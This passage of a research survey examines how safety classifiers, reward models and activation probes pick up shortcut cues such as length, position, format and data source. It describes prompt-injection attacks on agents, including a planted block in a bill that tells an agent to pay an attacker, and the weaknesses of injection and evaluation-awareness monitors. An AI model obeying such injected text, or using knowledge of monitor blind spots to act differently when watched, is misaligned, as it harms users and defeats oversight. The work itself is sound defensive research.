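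MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs conclusions from research papers with hallucinated answers written by a language model. A classifier given only the response reached an AUROC of 0.821, and word count alone gave 0.710. The two classes have different writers, so a classifier can succeed by telling the writers apart. AUROC was close to chance on two other benchmarks, BoolQ's yes-or-no reading questions (0.525) and PIQA's everyday physics problems (0.509).

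### Removing the pairs with the strongest cues

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote a procedure, Audit-Prune, for removing such cues from a dataset of paired answers. The user sets a target AUROC for the surface classifier, and the procedure looks for a large subset of pairs that meets it:

1. For each feature, calculate the average difference between the true and false answers in the remaining pairs.
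2. Fit the logistic regression to those pairs.
3. Give each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the average differences.
4. Delete the pair with the highest score, and repeat from the first step until the AUROC on held-out pairs is at or below the target.
5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUROC above the target, until no more can.

The score of pair $i$ is

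$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

where $\beta_f$ is the regression's weight on feature $f$, $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the pair's true and false answers in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference over the whole dataset. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average and 0 otherwise.

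Suppose true answers tend to have more negations and more words, and these features have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A pair whose true answer is two standard deviations higher in negations and one standard deviation longer scores $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. Another pair, whose true answer has fewer negations than its false answer but is one standard deviation longer, scores only 0.2, all from its length. Audit-Prune deletes the first pair long before the second, because the second helps balance the negations.

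With a target of 0.53, the procedure kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and then restored. On these pairs, the surface classifier had an AUROC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. Refitting after each deletion mattered, since the AUROC never fell below 0.583 when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order. AFLite, the filter that Le Bras and colleagues applied to SNLI, left an AUROC of 0.603 at the same size. This is expected, since AFLite removes whatever a classifier classifies easily, while Audit-Prune targets the six features directly.

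For the same reason, the 0.528 is weak evidence about any other cue. Namjoo and colleagues accept that richer features, or the questions themselves, might reveal more. The cleaning also changed the mix of topics, keeping 78 of 100 pairs about general misconceptions but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics.

### Truth classifiers when the cues are reversed

To find out whether the cues affected classifiers with access to meaning, Namjoo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of each of nine language models. Six were chat-style or text-generating models, for which the classifier used the final layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, as a basic probe does. They trained each classifier once on all 790 pairs and once on the 476 cleaned pairs.

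They tested the classifiers on two new sets of 131 question-answer pairs. In one set, a language model wrote false answers that were long, hedged and full of negations, and true answers that were short, plain statements. For a question about how much of the brain people use, a false answer might be "No, people probably don't use more than a tenth of their brains, even when they concentrate." The true one might be "People use nearly all of their brain every day." In the other set, the language model wrote without attention to style. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the classifier chose the true answer, so guessing scores 50.

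| Representations from | Reversed cues, all pairs | Reversed cues, cleaned pairs | Natural answers, all pairs | Natural answers, cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 45.8 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
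| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Six surface features only | 0 | 0 | 59.5 | 67.9 |

Five of the nine classifiers trained on all the pairs did worse than guessing on the reversed set. The classifier on Llama's activations chose the false answer in almost three-quarters of pairs, so style must have outweighed truth in much of what it learned. Training on the cleaned pairs improved eight of the nine classifiers, five of them by more than chance would explain. For those five, training on 476 random pairs gave no improvement, so the smaller training set did not cause the gain.

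Cleaning the data did not make these classifiers good at detecting truth. Two of them still scored below 50% on the reversed set. On the natural answers, none of the nine scores changed by a statistically significant amount, and the classifier with only the six surface features did about as well as those using a language model's representations. The surface-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong, so the faint association left in the cleaned data was enough to determine its answers when it had nothing else to use. A linear classifier on a bigger model's activations might do better, but its score on TruthfulQA alone wouldn't show that.

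### Reward models and the prompts they may ignore

A reward model scores a reply to a given prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models to write replies that people prefer. Like a classifier of prompt-response pairs, it gets both parts and may rely on only one. The usual training data consist of a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. Developers train the model to maximise

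$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in a probe. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Because each pair of replies usually appears with just one prompt, the model can widen nearly all the gaps by learning which replies look better in general.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, checked a published reward model for this by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with other prompts at random. The gaps stayed centred near their original values. Mao and colleagues then split the score into two parts:

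$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The prompt-free reward, $r_2$, depends only on the reply. The prompt-related reward, $r_1$, is what remains. Many splits satisfy this equation, so they added a condition on the gaps. Writing $\Delta r$ for the gap between the scores of replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, they choose $\Delta r_2$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

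The average is over the prompts that might have produced the two replies, weighted by how likely each prompt is. The prompt-related part must on average favor neither reply. The left-hand side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a simple search finds its value without training a second model.

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the first reply leads by 3 points under one and by 1 point under the other. The prompt-free gap is 2, because subtracting 2 from each lead leaves 1 and −1, and $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ average one half. If the first reply led by 3 points under one prompt and trailed by 3 under the other, the prompt-free gap would be 0 and the whole preference would come from the prompt.

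Mao and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets made from Reddit preferences. In the first, the preferred reply was the longer one 80% of the time. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly when the longer reply was preferred and shrank when it wasn't, as it would if the model were learning to reward length. When they changed the training to concentrate on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and postpone the rest, average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between two replies, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. Guessing scores about 50%, so neither model was much use, perhaps partly because the base model had only a billion parameters.

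The second dataset included extra examples, made from half of the data by adding an instruction to the prompt and swapping which reply was preferred. If the longer reply had originally won, the new prompt asked for the shortest possible response. A model has to read the prompt to get both versions right. After ordinary training, the prompt-free part dominated and favored the replies that people had originally rejected. RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original examples alone. With the extra examples included, the new method reached 51.6%, recovering nearly all of the loss.

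The method also helped with larger models and ordinary data. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82%, and accuracy on its safety questions rose from 67% to 81%. A prompt-free preference isn't always a bias, because a reply that threatens the user deserves a low score whatever the prompt was. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt-free and prompt-related parts of the score may not simply add up in every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score by itself.

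### What a random prompt does to the score

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that reward models do use the prompt, although the stable gaps might suggest that they hardly do. They tested six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring each reply with its own prompt and with four random ones. The reply's own prompt produced the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of replies, compared with 20% by chance. The random prompts lowered the scores by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. When they replaced the replies with one stock sentence as a control, the original prompt produced the highest score only about 20% of the time, so the models were responding to the match between prompt and reply rather than to the prompts alone.

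The two results are compatible because a random prompt can lower both scores in a pair by the same amount. If two replies score 5 and 3 with their own prompt and 1 and −1 with a random one, the gap is 2 both times. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that comparing only gaps cancels any shift the two replies share. It is also unclear what the gap should be when neither reply is related to the prompt. The swapped preferences in the second artificial dataset are a better test, because there the prompt determines which reply should win.

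Even a large drop in score might mean only that the score depends on whether the prompt and reply are about the same subject. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also tried prompts for related but different tasks, which lowered the scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. For most models this drop was smaller than the one random prompts caused, but it suggests that the scores depend on more than the broad topic.

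Shared shifts matter for safety classifiers because one threshold usually applies to every conversation. Adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a prompt leaves their ranking unchanged, but it can push them all over the threshold. In the reward models, the differences in average score between prompts contained useful information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score before selecting the top 30% of replies overall, the average helpfulness of the selected replies fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

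They also gave the reward models the same generic instruction in place of every prompt. Differences between the original prompts still accounted for 44% to 59% of the variation in scores, although human ratings of the same replies showed no such pattern. Replies evidently carry traces of the prompts that produced them, such as topic and style. Withholding the prompt from a classifier therefore doesn't remove all information about it, even when the classifier reads only text.

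How a safety classifier's score should change in this replacement test depends on the label. For a response label, the score should stay the same whatever the prompt. For an interaction label, the score should fall when a harmless request replaces a harmful one, unless the reply is harmful by itself.

### Replies that look harmless without the request

The reply "Yes, those are fine to take together" is good advice if the user asked about two vitamins, but dangerous if they asked about two medicines that interact. As with the companion chatbot's "You deserve a rest from all this", the reply alone doesn't show which case it is. A classifier given only the reply must score it the same in both cases, so more training data or a stronger model can't solve the problem.

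Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use exchange classifiers, which judge each reply in its full conversational context, because classifiers that see only the reply can miss harm that depends on the request. Open classifiers can also score the prompt and response together. *AERIC* (2026) compares its monitor for implicitly harmful dialogue with two that do, WildGuard and ShieldGemma-9B. ShieldGemma checks each pair against separate policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and the highest of the four scores is used. In tests during generation, both classifiers run again after every eight tokens on the prompt and the reply so far.

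Giving a classifier both the prompt and the response doesn't guarantee that it combines them. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues conclude from the higher scores on complete pairs that the response carries the information missing from the prompt. But adding the response provides both the evidence it contains on its own and the evidence in how it answers the prompt. Training the same classifiers on responses alone would help separate the two.

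A stricter check uses a test set in which every response appears twice, once with a prompt that makes it harmful and once with a prompt that makes it safe. A response-only classifier gives both copies the same score, so its AUROC on this set is exactly 0.5. A classifier with a higher AUROC must be using the prompts, and a prompt-only test on the same set would show whether the prompts alone are enough to achieve that result.

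## Predicting the label from length, position, format or data source

In inference datasets, most of the cues came from people who wrote each hypothesis with a label in mind. Safety datasets often pick up cues when a developer assembles the examples. The harmful examples may come from one source and the harmless ones from another, or all the positives may share a template or occur at the same point in a conversation. A classifier can then predict the label without using the content. A metadata-only test checks for this and is the strictest partial-input test, because it withholds all the content.

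Even carefully paired data can contain a length cue. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that character count alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.654, because the harmful requests are slightly longer (about 86 characters, against 74). They also compared how often four language models refused each kind of request. Matching the requests for length changed the difference in refusal rates by at most 0.024, so length doesn't explain the refusals, but it could still affect a probe trained on these requests.

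### Four numbers against 107,520

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested probes that detect injected instructions in an agent that operates websites. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, and planted an attack at one step of each task. The attack was a banner on the screenshot, a line in the text description of the page, or text returned by a tool. For each type of attack, they trained a linear probe on 107,520 activation values per step. The test set had 20 tasks, with 20 attacked steps and about 200 clean ones.

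They then trained a logistic regression on four numbers: the step's position in the task, the total number of steps, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The table gives AUROC.

| Where the attack was | Probe on activations | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Page text | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Tool output | 0.771 | 1.000 |

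The perfect scores come from the fourth number. It is zero for every clean step and positive for every step with added text, so a threshold just above zero separates the two classes. The researchers could calculate it only because they had both versions of each step, which a deployed monitor never has. The result shows that length alone can separate the classes in this test set, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on length.

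In another comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the attacks with harmless text of roughly the same length. The probe for page text scored the harmless version higher in 70% of the tasks, and the probe for tool outputs did so in 85%. Neither probe seems to have learned to recognize malicious text.

The banner probe needed a different check because a banner adds almost no tokens to the prompt. The researchers put three other banners of the same size and color in the same place on the same screenshots and scored them with the same probe.

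| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean screenshots as well as it separated attacks from clean screenshots, and it could not clearly distinguish gibberish from attacks. On average, it also scored gibberish higher than harmless commands, which would be strange for a detector of malicious meaning. Something about how the text looks probably accounts for much of the 0.998 result.

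But the probe may still respond to meaning. It scored the malicious banner above the harmless command in 18 of the 20 tasks, although the researchers had written only five harmless commands. The scrambled text also kept the punctuation and capitalization of the attacks, so it may have resembled an attack in ways that ordinary text does not. With 20 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe could still be moderately able to tell attacks from scrambled text. Li and colleagues added these checks after seeing the 0.998, ran them on only one model, and present them as a candidate method rather than a validated one.

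### Five versions of the same moment

Kale and Vishwanath found similar problems on a larger scale, using metadata that a deployed monitor would have. Their data come from AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent handles banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. They ran six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on every pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task, for about 23,000 runs per model. In an attacked run, the attacker's request is inside something the agent reads, such as a bill or an email. The probe gives a score each time the agent is about to act.

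In the standard evaluation, the positives are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are all other moments in the same attacked runs. The negatives fall earlier or later in the run, and the agent has usually just read less text. Seven numbers that measure these differences reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three describe length: that of the whole prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs so far combined. The position numbers alone scored 0.80 to 0.86.

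Kale and Vishwanath prepared five versions of the same moment to test how much the probes depended on such cues. In one example, the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, and the agent has just opened the file.

- **Real attack:** the file contains a marked block, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to send a payment to the attacker's account first.
- **Plain-text attack:** the file contains the same request without the block around it.
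- **Clean twin:** the file contains only the bill.
- **Harmless look-alike:** the file contains the same block, but the message inside is that a meeting has moved to Friday.
- **Harmless instruction:** the file contains a sentence meant for a human reader, such as "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop."

A good probe would flag only the two attacks. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, which contain no injection, and 98% of the look-alikes. These tests were in familiar applications, meaning the probe had trained on the same four applications but mostly on other tasks. The probe had still learned something about the injections, since it ranked real attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with only 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven numbers.

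### Training with matched negatives

A matched negative is a harmless example that shares a harmful example's incidental features. For each attack that used the marked block, Kale and Vishwanath added two matched negatives, its clean twin and a look-alike with a different harmless message from those in the test. They also added every other moment from runs without an attack, so that position no longer predicted the label. Finally, they added plain-text attacks as extra positives. The table gives the median percentage of cases that each probe flagged at the default threshold. For the new applications, they trained each probe on two of the four applications and tested it on the other two.

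| Test case | Should it raise an alarm? | Standard probe, familiar applications | With matched negatives, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | With matched negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | Yes | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| Clean twin | No | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | No | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |

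The improvement came mainly from the training data. Kale and Vishwanath also used a slightly different linear classifier, but with the standard training data that classifier still flagged 59% of the clean twins and 95% of the look-alikes in familiar applications. False alarms on harmless instructions also fell, although no probe had been trained on such instructions.

They then added the new examples one kind at a time, with the classifier and layer fixed. Adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs cut them only to 45%, so it mattered that the negatives came from the same moments as the attacks. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of the twins flagged. Adding both cut the two rates to 16% and 9%.

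The fix for formatting only partly carried over to other formats. All the look-alikes in training used the marked block. Kale and Vishwanath then put harmless messages after "TODO:" or a fake system-message header, both of which had appeared in the new probe's training data only with attacks. In familiar applications, the new probe flagged 49% of these messages, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on the standard data.

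### The cost in new applications

In new applications, the share of plain-text attacks that the probe flagged fell from 95% to 58%. Part of this drop came from the 0.5 threshold. The new probe's scores were lower overall in these applications, so fewer attacks passed the threshold, but it ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. The results also varied widely between models. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean twins were flagged, the new probe caught 96% of real attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. Training on three applications instead of two didn't help.

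Which probe is better depends partly on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 in familiar applications, training on matched negatives cuts the tool outputs sent to a second check from 315,000 per million to 74,000. But if a developer sets the threshold so that only 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs score above it, the standard probe catches more of the attacks that fooled the agent, a median of 87% compared with 74% for the probe trained on matched negatives. Most clean twins score below this stricter threshold, so the shortcut causes fewer false alarms. A developer who can collect normal traffic before deployment may therefore gain less from matched negatives than the false-alarm rates at 0.5 suggest.

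All of this evidence comes from one simulated environment with predictable places for attacks. AgentDojo also reuses a single attacker account in each application, so a probe might detect attacks in familiar applications from the account number. That can't work in new applications, where the new probe still ranked real attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.92. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who try to evade the probe.

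### An injection is not a harmful intention

An injection label shows only that someone planted an instruction. The user in these tests is innocent, so a probe could detect every injection and still fail to recognize a user who wants help with a poisoning. The label also doesn't show whether the agent obeyed. In the AgentDojo runs with the marked block, the agents carried out the attacker's task only 9% to 30% of the time.

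Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, measured how much this difference matters. They collected 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and split them by whether the model followed the injected instruction. They compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless inputs, which shared the attacks' template, and tested five methods of detecting injections from a model's internal state.

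PIShield, a probe trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones, detected failed attacks better than successful ones. On the Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. Both patterns held on the Gemma model, although the sizes of the differences varied. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections are easy for a probe to recognize and easy for the model to reject. If so, a high score from a probe like PIShield could mean that the attack is likely to fail.

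The successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in wording or length. To get more successes, the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with versions that added a directive to treat the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and none of the failed attacks had the directive, so a probe could have used it as a shortcut. The directive can't fully explain the split, which also appeared on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks had it.

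Kale and Vishwanath's probes also tended to do better on attacks that worked. In new applications, most of the attacks their new probe missed were ones the agent had ignored. That makes the misses less serious, but it also means a probe trained on one label can partly track another. Detecting this requires separate results for obeyed and ignored attacks.

### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

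A probe can learn format instead of the property it is meant to detect, even when the classes have the same length. Some researchers use probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because a model might behave better when it detects a test. The training data usually consist of benchmark questions for one class and chat messages for the other, so the label correlates with the prompt's layout.

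*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from context for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained the standard probe on questions from three benchmarks and on real users' opening messages to a chatbot, with the two groups matched for length. A language model then rewrote some of the users' messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the percentage of each group that the probe classified as evaluation. The second probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label.

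| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual lines from a benchmark | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two usual groups | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified nearly all the reformatted messages as tests. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style.

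The second row is harder to interpret because the data source still predicted the label, even though format no longer did. Every deployment prompt began as a message from the same collection of chats, and every casual evaluation prompt came from MuTual. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a probe could have scored this well by recognizing the source. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the result as the recovery of a genuine context signal, but it is also unclear how a model could recognize the first line of an ordinary conversation as part of a test. A stronger check would use casual evaluation prompts from a benchmark that the probe had not trained on.

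These probes don't detect harmful intent either. Neither classified any of the harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation.

### When the data source stops helping

Researchers often build large safety datasets by combining smaller ones. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, and merged two of the datasets for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those 11 datasets, the source of a prompt determines its label.

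The published size and malicious share of each dataset are enough to calculate a metadata-only score. Predicting the more common label in each prompt's dataset would be right for about 90% of the prompts. Scoring each prompt by its dataset's malicious share would give an AUROC of about 0.97. The source is also easy to detect from activations. A linear classifier trained on them identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

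Fomin tested how well a probe performs when it can't use this cue. In this method, called leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe is trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, and this is repeated for each dataset. The table compares the AUROC from this method with the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

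| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The results behind the averages vary widely between datasets. On Llama, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts when it had not trained on them, but only 43% of HarmBench prompts, although both datasets consist of harmful requests. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

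The drop doesn't prove that the probes relied on the data source. Leaving out a dataset also removes training examples of a kind of attack. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the share of their prompts that the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%, so training on similar requests from another source had evidently helped. Some of the fall in AUROC may also come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales can differ.

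Direct attempts to remove the shortcut had little overall effect. Fomin identified 14 features that predicted the label only when particular datasets were in the training data, but removing them changed the AUROC by just 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. The effects varied by dataset, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one set of email injections and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply remove the first and keep the second. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and none of the seven remedies in the study closed it.

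Some of the loss comes from the choice of threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* also leaves out one dataset at a time, but it ranks each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts. On Llama, the HarmBench prompts had an AUROC of 0.81, which suggests that a probe can rank them fairly well even if many score below 0.5. Adding a short instruction to classify the input raised the AUROC to 0.91, though the average gain across datasets was at most about four points. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". The researchers therefore don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

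### Harmless requests in harmful wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly whether probes for harmful requests respond to harm. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which they had not trained on.

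The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns, the probes labeled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wording alone was therefore often enough for the probes to flag a prompt. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe prompts with words such as "kill", including the question about stopping a Python process.

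These results show that the probes had not learned to separate harmful intent from the way people phrase harmful requests, but the activations may still contain that information. The harmless training prompts came from general collections of instructions and questions, so training did little to teach the probes to distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one with the same wording. Wang and colleagues did not train probes on the harmless rewrites, but Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that using the rewrites as matched negatives would remove many of the false alarms, at least for wording similar to the training data.

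## Why choosing response tokens does not remove the prompt

A researcher can test what a text classifier can learn from a response alone by deleting the prompt. For a probe, processing the whole conversation and using only the activations at the response tokens doesn't withhold the prompt, because a language model computes each token's activations from that token and all the tokens before it. The problem is clearest in deception probes, which are usually trained on data where both classes have identical responses and an earlier instruction determines the label.

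### What each token's activations can contain

Most chatbots run on decoder-only language models, in which information moves only forward through the text. Each token starts as a vector that represents just that token. In every layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each position separately. Attention is therefore the only route from one position to another, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. In symbols,

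$$x_j^{(l)} = F_l\big(x_1^{(l-1)}, x_2^{(l-1)}, \dots, x_j^{(l-1)}\big)$$

where $x_j^{(l)}$ is the activation at token $j$ after layer $l$, and $F_l$ is what the layer computes. Nothing after token $j$ appears on the right-hand side in any layer, so the activation depends on tokens 1 to $j$ and no others.

Suppose a user asks "Can dogs eat grapes?" and the model replies "Yes." The reply is dangerous because grapes are poisonous to dogs. The table treats each word and punctuation mark as one token. The last two columns show whether a token's activations can change if the user asks about carrots instead, or if the model replies "No."

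| Token | What its activations can draw on | Can change if "grapes" becomes "carrots" | Can change if "Yes" becomes "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | "Can" | No | No |
| dogs | "Can dogs" | No | No |
| eat | "Can dogs eat" | No | No |
| grapes | "Can dogs eat grapes" | Yes | No |
| ? | The whole question | Yes | No |
| Marker that opens the reply | The whole question | Yes | No |
| Yes | The question and "Yes" | Yes | Yes |
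| . | The question and the whole reply | Yes | Yes |

Attention at "Yes" can move information from "grapes" directly in the first layer. The information can also arrive in two steps, moving from "grapes" to the question mark in the first layer and from there to "Yes" in the second. A probe that uses only the activations at the two reply tokens can therefore score the grape and carrot conversations differently, while a text classifier given only "Yes." has to score them the same.

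Choosing prompt tokens does exclude the response text, because the activations at those tokens are the same whatever the model goes on to write. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) illustrates this with a model that processes images, where adding a second copy of the question after the image left the image's activations unchanged. If a model answers the same prompt with "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, a prompt-token probe gives both conversations the same score.

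Prompt activations can still help predict the response. Han and colleagues used them to predict whether a model would comply. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues used them to predict the response's length, the number of reasoning steps and the final answer to multiple-choice questions. But *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations during reasoning generally contained little information about the steps to come. Predictions got worse for more distant tokens, even within the next eight, except on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. The two results are compatible because it is easier to predict an answer's length than its wording.

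### Four ways to handle the prompt

Selecting response tokens changes only which activations the probe gets. The other three methods change what the language model computes, and each creates an input or a computation unlike those in training.

| Method | What the response activations can still draw on | What is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Select the response tokens | The whole prompt and the response so far | Nothing |
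| Delete the prompt and rerun the model | The response so far | A reply to no request |
| Substitute another prompt and rerun | The response so far and the substituted prompt | A reply that may not fit its request |
| Block attention to the prompt in every layer and rerun | The response so far | A computation the model never performed in training |

Deleting the prompt comes closest to an ordinary response-only test. The researcher runs the model on the response alone, stores the new activations and trains a new probe on them. The response may still reveal what the prompt was about, as it does for a text classifier. A chat model also rarely processes a response without a prompt, so the activations may be less informative than in normal use.

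*Telling FIBS* shows that deleting text can affect a probe's performance even when the probe never uses activations from the deleted tokens. In one test, models answered multiple-choice questions after getting a hint, and were then asked whether they would have given the same answer without it. The probes used only tokens from this follow-up exchange. On the Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 models, every AUROC was higher when the reasoning behind the earlier answer stayed in the conversation, although the difference on Kimi K3 was negligible for two of the four probe designs. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of deceptive cases but only 60% to 74% of honest ones, so some of the gain may have come from that mention.

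Substituting the prompt keeps the usual format of a request followed by a reply. The simplest version gives every response the same neutral prompt, which can't help the probe because it doesn't vary with the label. Prompts from other examples can be more realistic, but the developer has to assign them without regard to the label. If the probe stays fixed and only its prompts change, this becomes the counterfactual attentiveness test of Elazar and colleagues, which measures whether a trained classifier depends on the context. Either way, the original interaction label may be wrong for the new pair. For example, a "yes" that was harmful as a reply to the original prompt is harmless if the substituted prompt is a question about carrots.

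The reverse control fixes the response. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models that each have a secret word. In one condition, the user asks for a hint and the researchers insert the same neutral reply for every model. Any information about the secret word at the reply tokens must come from the model's internal state, because the reply doesn't contain it. Fixing the response removes response cues from the comparison, but differences in the prompt or the model can remain.

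Blocking attention is the most precise method, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because researchers have to do it in every layer. They set the attention scores from response tokens to prompt tokens so low that the corresponding weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow to compensate. *Language-Switching Triggers* describes a model that changes language after a trigger phrase. Blocking access to the phrase only in late layers had no effect, because earlier layers had already copied the information to later positions.

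They also have to block every indirect route. In the grape example, stopping "Yes" from attending to "grapes" would leave the question mark and the marker that opens the reply, which can both carry the same information. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) measured this kind of relay in a model that takes an image and answers with a letter. At the final token, blocking 32 attention heads (components that each perform a separate attention calculation) from attending to the image left the answer intact in 88.2% of cases. Blocking the tokens between the image and the final token from attending to the image left it intact in 96.4%, but blocking both routes left it intact in only 2.6%. Either test alone would have suggested that the blocked route hardly mattered.

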